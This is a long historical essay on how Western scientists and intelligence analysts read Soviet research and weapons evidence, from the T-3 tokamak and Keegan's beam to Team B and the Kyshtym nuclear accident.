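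In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Lev Artsimovich of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute announced that the electrons in the T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees. *August 1968*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, says the plasma had held this temperature for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. Princeton's rival machine, a stellarator, had never exceeded one million degrees or lasted longer than one thousandth of a second. Mel Gottlieb, who ran the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that this was impossible and that he must have measured runaway electrons. Runaway electrons are a small number of electrons that the electric field speeds up far beyond the rest, and they can distort instrument readings.

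Lyman Spitzer, the founder of Princeton's fusion research, published a warning nearly three years before the T-3 results that, according to a later letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly (*Tokamak vs stellerator*), "blindsided" the American programme. In Spitzer and Frieman's *Report from Culham*, published in December 1965, he noted that the largest tokamak was losing plasma about ten times more slowly than the usual formula predicted, while his own stellarator matched the formula. He concluded that the evidence from doughnut-shaped machines did not form a consistent picture. This conclusion was fair, but it made the tokamak look like an oddity when it was the better machine.

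The doubters had reasonable grounds. In 1958 British scientists announced a very high temperature in their machine, ZETA, and turned out to be wrong, as Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001) recount in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*. Physicists had also objected to how the Soviet team measured the temperature of the nuclei, which was from the energy of atoms escaping the plasma. The team checked this figure by counting neutrons from fusion reactions. Artsimovich told Tuck and Lubkin, in *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, that the two methods gave 4.5 and 5 million degrees, each with an error of about 10%. This agreement was good evidence, but the same laboratory had made both measurements.

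Artsimovich therefore invited the British fusion laboratory at Culham to measure T-3 for itself. The invitation showed that the Soviet scientists believed their own figures, since they would hardly have asked rivals to check figures they doubted. They could still have been sincerely wrong, as the British had been about ZETA.

The Culham team arrived in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They opened the tokamak's chamber to fit windows, fired a laser through the plasma and collected the light that the electrons scattered. A moving electron changes the wavelength of the light it scatters, and faster electrons produce a wider spread of wavelengths. The team could therefore calculate the temperature from the spread, and the number of electrons from the amount of scattered light.

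Physicists state such temperatures in electronvolts, each equal to about 11,600 degrees. For light scattered at right angles, the typical change in wavelength is about 2% at 100 electronvolts and 6% at 1,000. A few runaway electrons would hardly affect the measurement, because the spread of wavelengths depends on the speeds of all the electrons.

ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* says that by early August the team had directed the laser into 88 bursts of plasma, and that most temperatures were around 10 million degrees. The results appeared in Nature that November. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reports temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts and densities of 10 to 30 trillion electrons per cubic centimetre. It says the figures agreed with other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

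American laboratories had started moving toward tokamaks before Princeton decided, instantly by ITER's account, to convert its stellarator into one. Artsimovich had toured the United States that spring, and Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) reported in July that Princeton, MIT and three other institutions were already proposing tokamak experiments. His visit and newer data had evidently persuaded many physicists that a tokamak was worth trying, although he had advised the Americans to wait a year or two until his team was sure of its interpretation. The laser measurements removed the main reason for holding back, and Princeton's converted machine matched the T-3 results within about six months.

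Few observers of Soviet science could bring their own instruments into a Soviet laboratory, but outsiders today can download some Chinese AI models and run their own tests on them.

### Where the time went

| Result | Published | In English | Recognised in the West | Used in the West | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ufimtsev's edge waves | 1962 | 1971 | Mid-1970s | 1977, in Have Blue | Translating, 9 years |
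| Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory | 1968; proofs in 1971 | 1968 or 1969; proofs in 1971 | 1969 by mathematicians, 1986 by computer scientists | 1980s | Noticing, about 17 years |
| Levin's search problems | 1973 | 1973 | Still only partly in 1984 | 1970s, but through Cook and Karp | Noticing, more than 10 years |
| T-3 temperatures | 1968 | 1968, at the conference | 1969 | About 1970 | Accepting, about a year |

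The nine years it took the Air Force to translate Ufimtsev's book were probably also a delay in noticing. Translating a technical book takes about nine weeks, so most of the delay must have come before anyone chose the book. A faster translation service would not have shortened that part.

None of the three delays mattered much for T-3 after the 1968 announcement. The physicists had the figures and understood them but did not believe them. Disbelief is in practice a different problem from failure to notice a result, because a digest or an index can help a reader who has not found a paper, but a sceptic who has read it needs a new measurement.

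Secrecy caused little of the delay in any of the four cases. Vapnik and Chervonenkis lost about a year because a statistician did not recognise their subject, and Levin waited until the year after his first talks to submit his paper because he hoped for better results.

### The cases nobody remembers

These four results are famous because they turned out to be right and important, so they don't show that neglected Soviet papers in general deserved attention. The translated articles that American referees judged for the 1962 study are a better guide to ordinary Soviet work. The referees would have rejected most of the articles from two of the three journals.

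Some Soviet claims deserved doubt. In 1959 Sergei Yablonsky, a mathematician with considerable official power, announced that he had proved that brute-force search was unavoidable for certain problems. Kolmogorov disputed this, and Trakhtenbrot writes that there was a gap between what Yablonsky had proved and what he said it meant. Western readers who missed Yablonsky's paper missed some interesting mathematics, but it also didn't mislead them into thinking the question was settled.

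Soviet results that Western scientists took up quickly are just as easy to forget. In 1961 M. S. Ioffe of the Kurchatov Institute, where Artsimovich also worked, announced that extra magnetic fields could stabilise the plasma in another type of fusion machine. Western physicists took up his result quickly, and by 1965 Spitzer could list six machines that had confirmed it, four of them in Britain, France and the United States, but there is no dramatic story to tell about it. Fortnow recalls finding his adviser at MIT in the 1980s with a group of Russian students and postdocs, translating a new paper by the Moscow mathematician Alexander Razborov word by word. They had noticed the paper without delay and hoped it would settle the question that Cook and Levin had raised, though it did not.

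Remembered cases also can't be used to calculate the average delay. If nobody ever noticed a good Soviet paper, its delay has no end date, and the paper cannot appear in a table like the one above.

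## Secret weapons programmes and the published literature, 1972–1992

Vapnik, Levin and Artsimovich wanted other scientists to know what they had found, but people in Soviet weapons laboratories were not free to publish their main work. By the 1970s American analysts were learning about weapons mostly from satellites and radio receivers. Even so, American and British agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the same years a retired head of US Air Force intelligence wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was close to having a beam that could destroy missiles in flight.

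### Why sensors overtook journals

In the late 1940s, American reports on Soviet weapons were sometimes little more than guesses based on other countries' technology. Smith mentions that the basic data in an October 1949 memorandum on Soviet air-to-air missiles came entirely from German designs. Spies could not do much better because the Soviet Union was so closed.

A missile test is much harder to keep secret. Soviet designers put sensors on the important parts of a missile and had the readings radioed to the ground so they could find the cause of a failure. American receivers picked up the same signals. Analysts had to work out which part each of the hundreds of traces came from, and then adjusted computer models of the missile until they matched its observed flights.

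Satellites could even show that something did not exist. The American CORONA satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet intercontinental missile complexes by September 1964, and a 1968 intelligence report stated with confidence that the Soviet Union had built no new ones in the past year. Nobody could have learned that from journals, and by Smith's account the CIA's weapons analysts used open sources only "occasionally". Clark's rule that missing evidence cannot disprove a programme does not hold when the object is too big to hide and cameras have photographed everywhere it could be.

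Better data did not always end arguments. In early 1963, after experts had studied the signals and flight path of a new Soviet missile, the SS-8, for two years, the agencies still could not agree whether its warhead weighed about 3,500 pounds or about 17,500. Three special meetings followed, and most of the experts came to favour the smaller figure. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency held out until November 1964, when the Soviet Union showed the missile in a public parade and it was clearly too small for the larger warhead.

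Sensors worked best on things that flew, transmitted or took up a lot of ground. Smith lists chemical and biological warfare among the hardest problems, mainly because of the kind of access analysts needed. From above, a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look like one that grows them for vaccines.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Within about two years the Soviet leadership had created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. It secretly ran a large part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, alongside military laboratories.

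American analysts suspected several Soviet military sites of biological weapons work in the 1970s, and from 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But Western agencies underestimated the size of the programme and how much of it was in civilian institutes. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones, and officials who expected Soviet leaders to reason the same way had little cause to look for a huge programme.

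The administration also had trouble being believed. In 1981 it had accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Several scientists then found that samples of the yellow spots were bee droppings, which gave anyone who followed the dispute a reason to doubt the next accusation.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but in 1980 Soviet medical and legal journals published articles that blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had also disputed the yellow rain claims, thought the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city, and in 1994 they reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in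 a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. False papers in respectable journals are harder for analysts to allow for than papers removed by censors.

Honest papers could not have shown whether there was a weapons programme either. The Readex blog post *Risk and Reward* describes Soviet plague and anthrax research among the JPRS translations of the early 1960s. Soviet doctors had good reason to study both diseases, which occurred naturally in the country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks such papers are 95% likely to appear if there is a weapons programme and 90% likely if there is not. If the analyst had put the chance of a programme at 20%, finding the papers would raise it to only 21% by Zlotnick's rule. The papers could show who had the skill to work on dangerous bacteria, but not what else those people were doing.

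Western governments learned most of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. By most accounts, the programme he described was about ten times as large as British and American officials had thought. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts were evasive, but the visitors saw enough to support his account. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and later said that the organisation had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

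Researchers have questioned some of Alibek's more dramatic claims, but his word is not the only evidence that a very large programme existed. Unlike the defectors Sinkov had described, Pasechnik and Alibek were senior enough to know about more than one part of the work.

### Keegan's beam

The trade magazine Aviation Week (May 1977) said in an editorial that the Soviet Union might soon have a beam weapon that could stop America's entire ballistic missile force. The claim came largely from Major General George Keegan, who had retired as head of Air Force intelligence that January. He believed Soviet scientists were testing a device near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that would fire atomic particles at close to the speed of light.

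Robinson (1977) set out Keegan's evidence in *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, published in the same issue. Satellites had photographed a building 700 feet long with very thick walls. They had also recorded workers cutting chambers in solid granite and making steel segments for spheres about 18 metres across. Tank cars brought liquid hydrogen, and the site later produced large hydrogen flames.

Keegan's team used Soviet publications to answer the sceptics. When American scientists said that liquid hydrogen was too dangerous to use in the equipment, the team found Soviet papers about using it that way. The team examined seven areas of technology that a beam weapon would need and concluded that Soviet scientists had succeeded in all of them.

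That was good evidence of skill but weak evidence of what was inside the building. It also made the case depend on seven separate judgements. If each independently had an 80% chance of being right, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven were right (0.8<sup>7</sup>). Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected on similar grounds. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) quotes him as saying that one worst-case analysis may be right, but never something that depends on a whole group of them.

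Most of the government, including the CIA, the Secretary of Defense and President Carter, also rejected Keegan's claim of a breakthrough. The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977) carried a Pentagon statement calling the possibility "remote". Specialists had already heard the evidence in private. An Air Force panel studied it for three days and rejected nearly all of it. According to one of Robinson's sources, the CIA's nuclear panel accepted that there was a massive Soviet research effort but not Keegan's explanation of the site.

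Keegan's supporters replied that some of these physicists had worked on Seesaw, a failed American beam project, and could not accept that anyone else might succeed. Clark had warned about such experts. This was a fair reason to ask for a second opinion, but the physicists could have been right even if their motives were bad.

The site's purpose became clear in September 1992, when foreign visitors toured it. Pike reports that it was a test station for nuclear rockets, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and expels it through a nozzle. The Soviet Union had been working on such rockets for more than 30 years, according to a CIA paper. Pike calls Keegan's mistake one of the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. That judgment is harsh on the agencies that had refused to accept Keegan's view, although they had not identified the site either. Pike also acknowledges that American intelligence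 reportedly saw more than half a dozen tests around 1976, which does not fit the dates the Soviets gave.

Keegan lost the argument, but Pike credits the uproar with the political push for a larger American programme, including a chemical laser project that began in 1978. Some young Soviet scientists who had read the Western reports were delighted to be sent to Semipalatinsk to work on "Keegan's beam", then disappointed to learn that it didn't exist.

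Researchers at RAND read the same kind of literature more cautiously. In two notes listed by The Black Vault, one dated August 1981, they used Soviet publications to ask whether a particle-beam weapons programme existed. In a later report based on 15 years of papers, RAND found that Soviet scientists had since the early 1970s been actively studying how intense electron beams travel through air, so Keegan was right that the research was serious.

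Kassel (1985), in *Soviet Free-Electron Laser Research*, found that Soviet theory was vigorous and came from outstanding scientists, but that the published experiments did not match it. Either the experimenters were working in secret or there were few experiments to publish. Kassel noted that he was describing only what the literature reflected.

### The lasers at Sary Shagan

In 1985 the Pentagon claimed in its annual booklet on Soviet forces that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers capable of attacking satellites. It illustrated the claim with a drawing of a beam rising from a domed building at Sary Shagan, another test range in Kazakhstan. Drawing on Soviet documents, Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that in February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed letting Americans see the site, but the Communist Party's Central Committee refused.

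The staff who wrote *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, now in the National Security Archive, feared that the equipment would embarrass them. One laser looked "like a museum item", and visitors would conclude that the Soviet Union was either extremely backward or hiding its real work. Secrecy in this case was protecting a weak weapon, but American officials could easily have taken the refusal as a sign of a powerful one.

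Velikhov got his way two years later, on 8 July 1989, when he brought a group of Americans to the site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had arranged the trip with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Unlike the Culham team in Moscow, the visitors did not measure the beam. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) is based on Soviet briefings and on what the visitors could see.

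One system combined 19 ruby lasers of five watts each. The other was a carbon dioxide laser with an output of 20 kilowatts, but only one or two kilowatts reached the aiming mirrors. The computer used punched cards. The staff had tracked aircraft fitted with special reflectors at up to 60 or 70 kilometres, but they had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

The visitors said that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. A thousand times even the one or two kilowatts that got through the optics is at least a megawatt. The laser turned about 5% of the energy it consumed into light, so a steady megawatt would have needed 20 megawatts of power, but the whole complex had only five. The mirrors also had no cooling, which the visitors could see.

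The Pentagon did not change its estimate. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the visitors' videotape confirmed what the department had been saying for four years (*Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*, 1989). The department was asking Congress for $94.5 million that year for similar American weapons, citing the Soviet threat. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, made the better objection that the group had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military effort.

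The Soviet staff paper partly supports Gaffney. It mentions a laser weapon for air defence elsewhere on the range and plans for a new anti-satellite project. It also describes one of the two systems as a mock-up for aiming laser weapons, whereas the hosts told the visitors that the site was for laser radar. Near the lasers, the visitors saw an empty underground room 70 metres long, built around 1970 for a high-powered laser that the Soviets had abandoned. An article in Physics Today (1989) describes the empty structures at the range as a relic of early enthusiasm for beam weapons. The Soviet Union had wanted a laser weapon and was still trying to build one, but the lasers at Sary Shagan could not do what the Pentagon said they could.

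von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who was on the trip, later compared the costs of checking such sites. Monitoring stations to detect scattered laser light would cost millions of dollars, while a team of inspectors would need about $10,000 in air fares. The drawback is that inspectors need an invitation, and the Soviet authorities had taken more than two years to give one.

### Team B and mirror-imaging

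Keegan's complaint that experts judged the Soviets by American experience was part of a wider quarrel. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, see the same secret information as the official estimators and write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. Several members of the president's intelligence advisory board had asked for the rival assessment because they thought the official estimates were too complacent. Team B's members were already more sceptical of Soviet aims than the official estimators.

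The U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) calls mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest flaw in the estimates. Photographs and radio signals showed what the Soviet Union had built but not why, and the estimators inferred the reason from American ideas. Most American officials thought that nuclear war would be suicide and that nuclear weapons were useful only to deter it. They assumed that Soviet leaders agreed and would stop building once they had enough to deter an attack. But Soviet military writers did not treat deterring a war and being able to fight one as alternatives. Team B accused the estimators of giving too little weight to this large body of "soft" evidence because they preferred things they could count.

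Team B could point to a long run of mistakes. In 1964 the estimators predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, and the real number was 1,371. Garthoff shows that their long-range forecasts were too low every year from 1963 to 1968, which suggests a wrong assumption rather than bad luck. He also shows that in 1965 they explicitly assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

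Team B's own forecasts did worse than its criticism of the past:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| SS-16 mobile missile | The official forecast of a small force was too low | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was not holding it back | Soviet leaders had just slowed it, and kept it slow for nine years |

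Team B also thought that a Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, and described the scale of Soviet particle-beam work as "difficult to overestimate". Only five months later, Graham, who had sat on Team B, thought Keegan's version of that threat went too far. On submarine detection, Team B treated a lack of evidence for a new Soviet method as ominous. It made the same mistake as Clark's colleague who attributed a secret mission to every satellite.

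Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong. He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped negotiate the arms agreements that Team B's supporters disliked, but the numbers of bombers and missiles do not depend on his opinions. According to a 2025 introduction to the State Department's text, Team B changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks that it had little direct effect, and that when later estimates of particular weapons moved closer to Team B's, it was because of new evidence.

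Team B's mistake was to infer that because the Soviets did not think like Americans, they were more dangerous than Americans thought. The missile forecasts show why this does not follow. The estimators had assumed that the Soviet Union shared America's stated aim of deterring an attack. But America, with that same aim, had chosen to build more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Expecting the Soviets to do as Americans had done would have improved the forecasts.

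In other cases, dropping the American viewpoint would have lowered the estimate. Soviet air defences did not seem worth their cost against American bombers, so some American analysts wrongly concluded that the SA-5 air defence missile must have been designed to stop ballistic missiles as well. Soviet planners were also thinking of the air forces of Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. For biological weapons, dropping the American viewpoint would have raised the estimate, because the Americans had given theirs up and the Soviets had not. An analyst who notices mirror-imaging knows that an estimate rests on a bad reason, but still needs evidence about the other country to make a better one.

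### Scientists who read their own field

The Foreign Applied Sciences Assessment Center (FASAC) commissioned reviews of foreign science from American scientists active in the same fields, according to its report *The Soviet applied information sciences in a time of change*. For its *Soviet Space Science Research*, a panel of eight used published papers, popular articles and their own contacts with Soviet colleagues. The six specialists who wrote FASAC's *Climate research in the former Soviet Union* found active research in every area they examined, but its quality was mixed.

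This dealt with several of the earlier problems. A working scientist can tell an important paper from a routine one, which a screener with a list of priority subjects often cannot. A panel that covers a whole field is also less likely than the CIA's cybernetics analysts to mistake relabelled work for new research. But the panel's members could not read papers that the Soviet authorities had kept secret. Like Wiesner's panel on cybernetics, they also might have gained funding for their own fields by reporting a Soviet threat.

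No one seems to have published a study comparing FASAC's judgements with what people later found in Soviet laboratories. The record of other outside experts is encouraging. They were right about Keegan's beam and the size of the SS-8. According to von Hippel's comments on Smith's review, academic seismologists told the US government in the 1980s that the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves differently from the rock in Nevada. Officials did not believe them, and the Reagan administration wrongly accused the Soviet Union of testing bombs above the agreed 150-kiloton limit.

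These are remembered successes, so they probably make experts as a group look better than they are. Team B was also a panel of outsiders. The important difference is that its sponsors chose members for their views, while FASAC chose them for their knowledge of a field.

### Heuer's table

Heuer's remedy, the analysis of competing hypotheses, did not depend on finding better people. Analysts using it list every reasonable explanation and all the significant evidence in a table, then judge how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. They can discard items that fit every explanation equally well, because those don't help them choose. They try to disprove explanations instead of collecting support for a favourite, check how far the answer depends on a few items, and say what future evidence would change their minds.

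Applied to Semipalatinsk, the method would have exposed the weakness of Keegan's case. The last column uses what Pike reports from the 1992 visit:

| Evidence | As part of a beam weapon | As part of a nuclear rocket site |
|---|---|---|
| Huge thick-walled building | Housed the accelerator and its power supply | Housed equipment to service three test reactors |
| Underground steel spheres | Captured energy from nuclear explosions | Stored liquid hydrogen |
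| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplied the beam tubes | Filled the storage tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Tracked the beam | Monitored radiation |
| Hydrogen flames | Burned off gas after beam tests | Came from the rocket reactors |

Each of the five items fits the rocket at least as well as the beam, so together they gave no reason to prefer the beam. Keegan's case looked strong because he had an explanation for every item.

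A table cannot correct for an explanation that nobody has put in it, and Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested the correct one, a nuclear rocket. Robinson mentions about 20 explanations that the sceptics offered, including a site for testing jet engines and one for testing commercial reactors. The reactor idea was close. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began and saw no obvious use for one, so the sceptics may have been mirror-imaging too.

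Tests of Heuer's method on real analysts have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with known correct probabilities and randomly assigned them to use the method or not. Those who used it did not follow all the steps. There was mixed evidence that it made them less inclined to favour their first idea, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. One short exercise cannot show how the method would perform over months of work on a real weapons site, where analysts have time to look for new evidence and new explanations.

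## Reading Soviet research on nuclear safety and nuclear winter, 1976–1991

Soviet scientists also studied nuclear accidents, reactor safety and the climate after a nuclear war. This work on preventing disasters and understanding their effects is closer to AI safety research than any Soviet work on missiles or lasers. Western readers used some of it to reconstruct a secret accident. They misread some of it because they assumed that good safety research meant safe practice, or that research put to political use was done in bad faith.

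### An accident in the ecology journals

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium works near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957* describes underground steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, with heat exchangers to remove the heat from the waste. The cooling failed on one tank, and the chemical explosion that followed released 20 million curies of radioactivity, about a tenth of which spread beyond the site. The authorities told the public nothing. *The Kyshtym Explosion*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, says they evacuated the three worst-hit villages within ten days and four more by the end of 1958.

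Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist in exile in London, mentioned the secret explosion in passing in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), a New Scientist article about scientists and the Soviet state. He had assumed that Western experts knew about it. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "rubbish", according to *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (Patterson, 1979), a review of Medvedev's later book of the same name. Medvedev decided to use published Soviet research to prove the explosion had happened.

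Medvedev knew whose papers to look for. In 1958 an old professor had invited him to work at one of the secret stations studying the effects of the fallout. He refused because he would have had to accept a ban on publishing, but he knew some of the people who went. Their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when the censors relaxed. Flerov had inferred a secret American project because physics papers stopped appearing, but Medvedev also had his former colleagues' new papers to read. They described "experimental" contamination of lakes, soil and animals in places they did not identify.

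Some of this work had been available to Western experts for years. In 1971, Soviet scientists presented one such study at a United Nations conference in Geneva, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked a question about it.

Medvedev visited Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, around the end of 1977. John Trabalka and two colleagues there then repeated his search. *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) began with the accounts of Medvedev and another émigré, Lev Tumerman, and with heavily edited files that the CIA had released. Tumerman had driven through the area around 1960. He remembered road signs telling drivers not to stop for 20 or 30 kilometres, and chimneys standing where houses had been. He carefully distinguished what he had seen from what local people had told him about an explosion.

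Most of the evidence came from the ecology papers. Stanley Auerbach, a member of the team, explained it to American regulators in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing by Oak Ridge on "Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident"* (May 1979). The team had found at least 115 articles, published in many journals over about ten years, and only one even named the province.

The contamination was too heavy and widespread for an experiment. The ecologists reported up to 3.4 thousandths of a curie of strontium-90 per square metre, which is nearly enough to harm living things. One contaminated plot measured 100 metres by 100, and Auerbach thought it unlikely that anyone would have treated so much land on purpose. The ecologists had also collected 21 contaminated deer, which must have come from a larger herd, and because deer roam widely, the contaminated area had to be large.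 Three lakes that appeared repeatedly in the papers ranged from about 4.5 to 20 square kilometres.

To find the site, the team listed the trees, animals, soils and lakes in the papers and compared them with Soviet books on where each occurs. Many regions have birch woods or lakes of that size, but the whole combination occurred only in the part of Chelyabinsk Province where the émigrés had placed the explosion. Auerbach estimated that nine to twelve years had passed between the contamination and some of the measurements made in the 1960s, which fitted a release in the late 1950s.

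### What the isotopes revealed

Nuclear fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in similar amounts, and both have half-lives of about 30 years, so in ordinary nuclear waste they stay about equally radioactive for decades. In the Soviet soil samples the strontium was more than 100 times as radioactive as the caesium, so something must have removed most of the caesium before the release. Auerbach could think of two explanations. The plant might have heated the waste, since caesium turns to vapour at about 400°C, or Soviet engineers might have extracted the caesium to make radiation sources for sterilising food.

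Another isotope, cerium-144, indicated the age of the waste. It has a half-life of about 285 days, so it fades much faster than strontium. New fission products give off about 35 times as much radioactivity from cerium-144 as from strontium-90, and after *t* days the ratio is roughly

35 × 2<sup>−*t*/290</sup>

The ratio of cerium-144 to strontium-90 activity in the waste is about 15 after one year, 6 after two and less than one half after five. Cerium dominated at the start of one of the Soviet lake studies, so the Oak Ridge team concluded that the waste had been only one or two years old when it escaped. This counted against Medvedev's idea of an eruption from a long-established waste dump. Russian measurements published after the Cold War supported what the team had worked out, from papers on pond life and deer, about the age and unusual composition of waste in a secret plant. They put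 the cerium-to-strontium ratio in the fallout at about 12, which implies an age of about 15 months, and the strontium at about 75 times the caesium.

Auerbach and Medvedev disagreed most about quantities. Medvedev had calculated that one lake held a billion curies of strontium-90, which was more than all the waste tanks at Hanford, the American plutonium works, held after decades of production. He assumed that the lake had no outlet and that everything that fell on the surrounding land had drained into it. Auerbach's team found that the lake did have an outlet, and that isotopes in soil would not have moved so far in ten years. They estimated between 100,000 and a million curies.

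One commissioner asked Auerbach whether he had also seen secret intelligence about the accident. Auerbach called it a very difficult question, but said that what he was telling them did not depend on such intelligence. A year later, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980) wrote in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* that the Soviet ecology literature appeared to confirm an accidental release of fission waste in the winter of 1957–58.

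### The rival reading

Other American specialists were unconvinced. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a 1979 analysis in *Science* by Stratton and colleagues, who thought a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable". The fullest alternative explanation came from Soran and Stillman at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982), they accepted that there was a contaminated area but attributed it to years of carelessness rather than an accident.

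Soran and Stillman reasoned from Hanford, because they believed that the Soviets had copied it. Hanford returned its reactor cooling water to the Columbia River, which carries an average of 121,000 cubic feet of water a second. The Techa carries only about 95 to 130, so if Mayak did the same there, the river would dilute the radioactivity a thousand times less. Soviet officials would have had to move the villagers away and burn their houses, which would explain the chimneys Tumerman saw. Soran and Stillman blamed the dead land on acid rain from the plant's smokestack. They also suggested that the Soviets had poured waste into a pond, and that when the pond dried out, the wind had blown contaminated clay across the countryside.

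The argument about the river was good. But acid rain cannot explain strontium in deer, and *Russian Kyshtym incident*, an article in the journal Nuclear Safety, rejected that part of the explanation. The pond was a better explanation, but Soran and Stillman expected it to concentrate caesium and strontium together, which left the missing caesium unexplained.

They came surprisingly close to the truth in one passage. If the pond had contained ammonium nitrate and a solvent, they wrote, the mixture could have exploded as it dried, causing a chemical explosion of nuclear waste. But they concluded that carelessness was more likely than any disaster. The Department of Energy had asked for the study because Medvedev's story was affecting the American debate about nuclear waste. The department would have welcomed a finding that no waste store had exploded, though that does not make the authors dishonest.

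The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989, as IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, records. Later publications, including a review by Norway's radiation authority, DSA (2008), make it possible to say who was right:

| Claim | Made by | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding waste contaminated a large area in 1957–58 | Medvedev; the Oak Ridge team thought a waste accident the best explanation | Right |
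| One lake held a billion curies of strontium-90 | Medvedev | Impossible: about 2 million curies of all isotopes left the site |
| Hundreds of people died | Medvedev | Unconfirmed |
| The waste was one to two years old and had lost its caesium | Oak Ridge | Right |
| Carelessness explains the contamination without an accident | Soran and Stillman | Wrong |
| The plant had been polluting the Techa for years | Soran and Stillman | Right: it discharged waste there from 1949 to 1956 |
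| Wind could spread waste from a drying pond | Soran and Stillman | Right, but it happened in 1967, at a different lake |

Medvedev was therefore right that the event happened, but his account of its size was unreliable. The Oak Ridge team did best because they used his method and checked his arithmetic. Soran and Stillman found two real sources of pollution but wrongly treated them as a reason to doubt that there was a third.

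The CIA had heard about the accident long before Medvedev wrote about it. Arcadia's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* blames the agency's secrecy for the lack of Western press coverage. That is only partly fair, because a Danish newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958, which it linked to weapons tests, and an Austrian newspaper followed in 1959. Medvedev complained that intelligence agencies were too preoccupied with secrets to make good use of public information. His complaint had some merit here, because the CIA's released files contained rumours of several different accidents, and the ecology papers could have helped its analysts choose between them.

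### Reactor safety in print and in the plants

Soran and Stillman wrote that the Soviets had apparently learned from Kyshtym. Their evidence was a 1975 article in which A. I. Burnazyan, a deputy health minister, recommended putting nuclear power stations in thinly populated areas, with a protective zone where nobody lived permanently. The article shows that a senior official knew sensible siting rules, but not that anyone followed them. In 1975 the Soviets were building the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine and, about three kilometres away, the town of Pripyat, where nearly 50,000 people lived by 1986.

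Burnazyan also described how two sealed water circuits kept radioactivity away from the outside water supply at stations with VVERs, Soviet reactors similar to the pressurised-water reactors common in the West. Chernobyl had a different type, the RBMK, in which water boiled in the reactor itself and the steam went straight to the turbines. The article's description did not fit more than a dozen Soviet reactors, so it would have misled a reader who took it as a guide to Soviet reactors in general.

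Western engineers knew how the RBMK differed from most Western reactors. Soviet designers had described it at conferences and in journals, and foreign delegations had visited the first one, near Leningrad. Its main weakness is that the chain reaction can speed up when the cooling water turns to steam. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also slows the neutrons, as the chain reaction requires, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer, leaving more to sustain the reaction.

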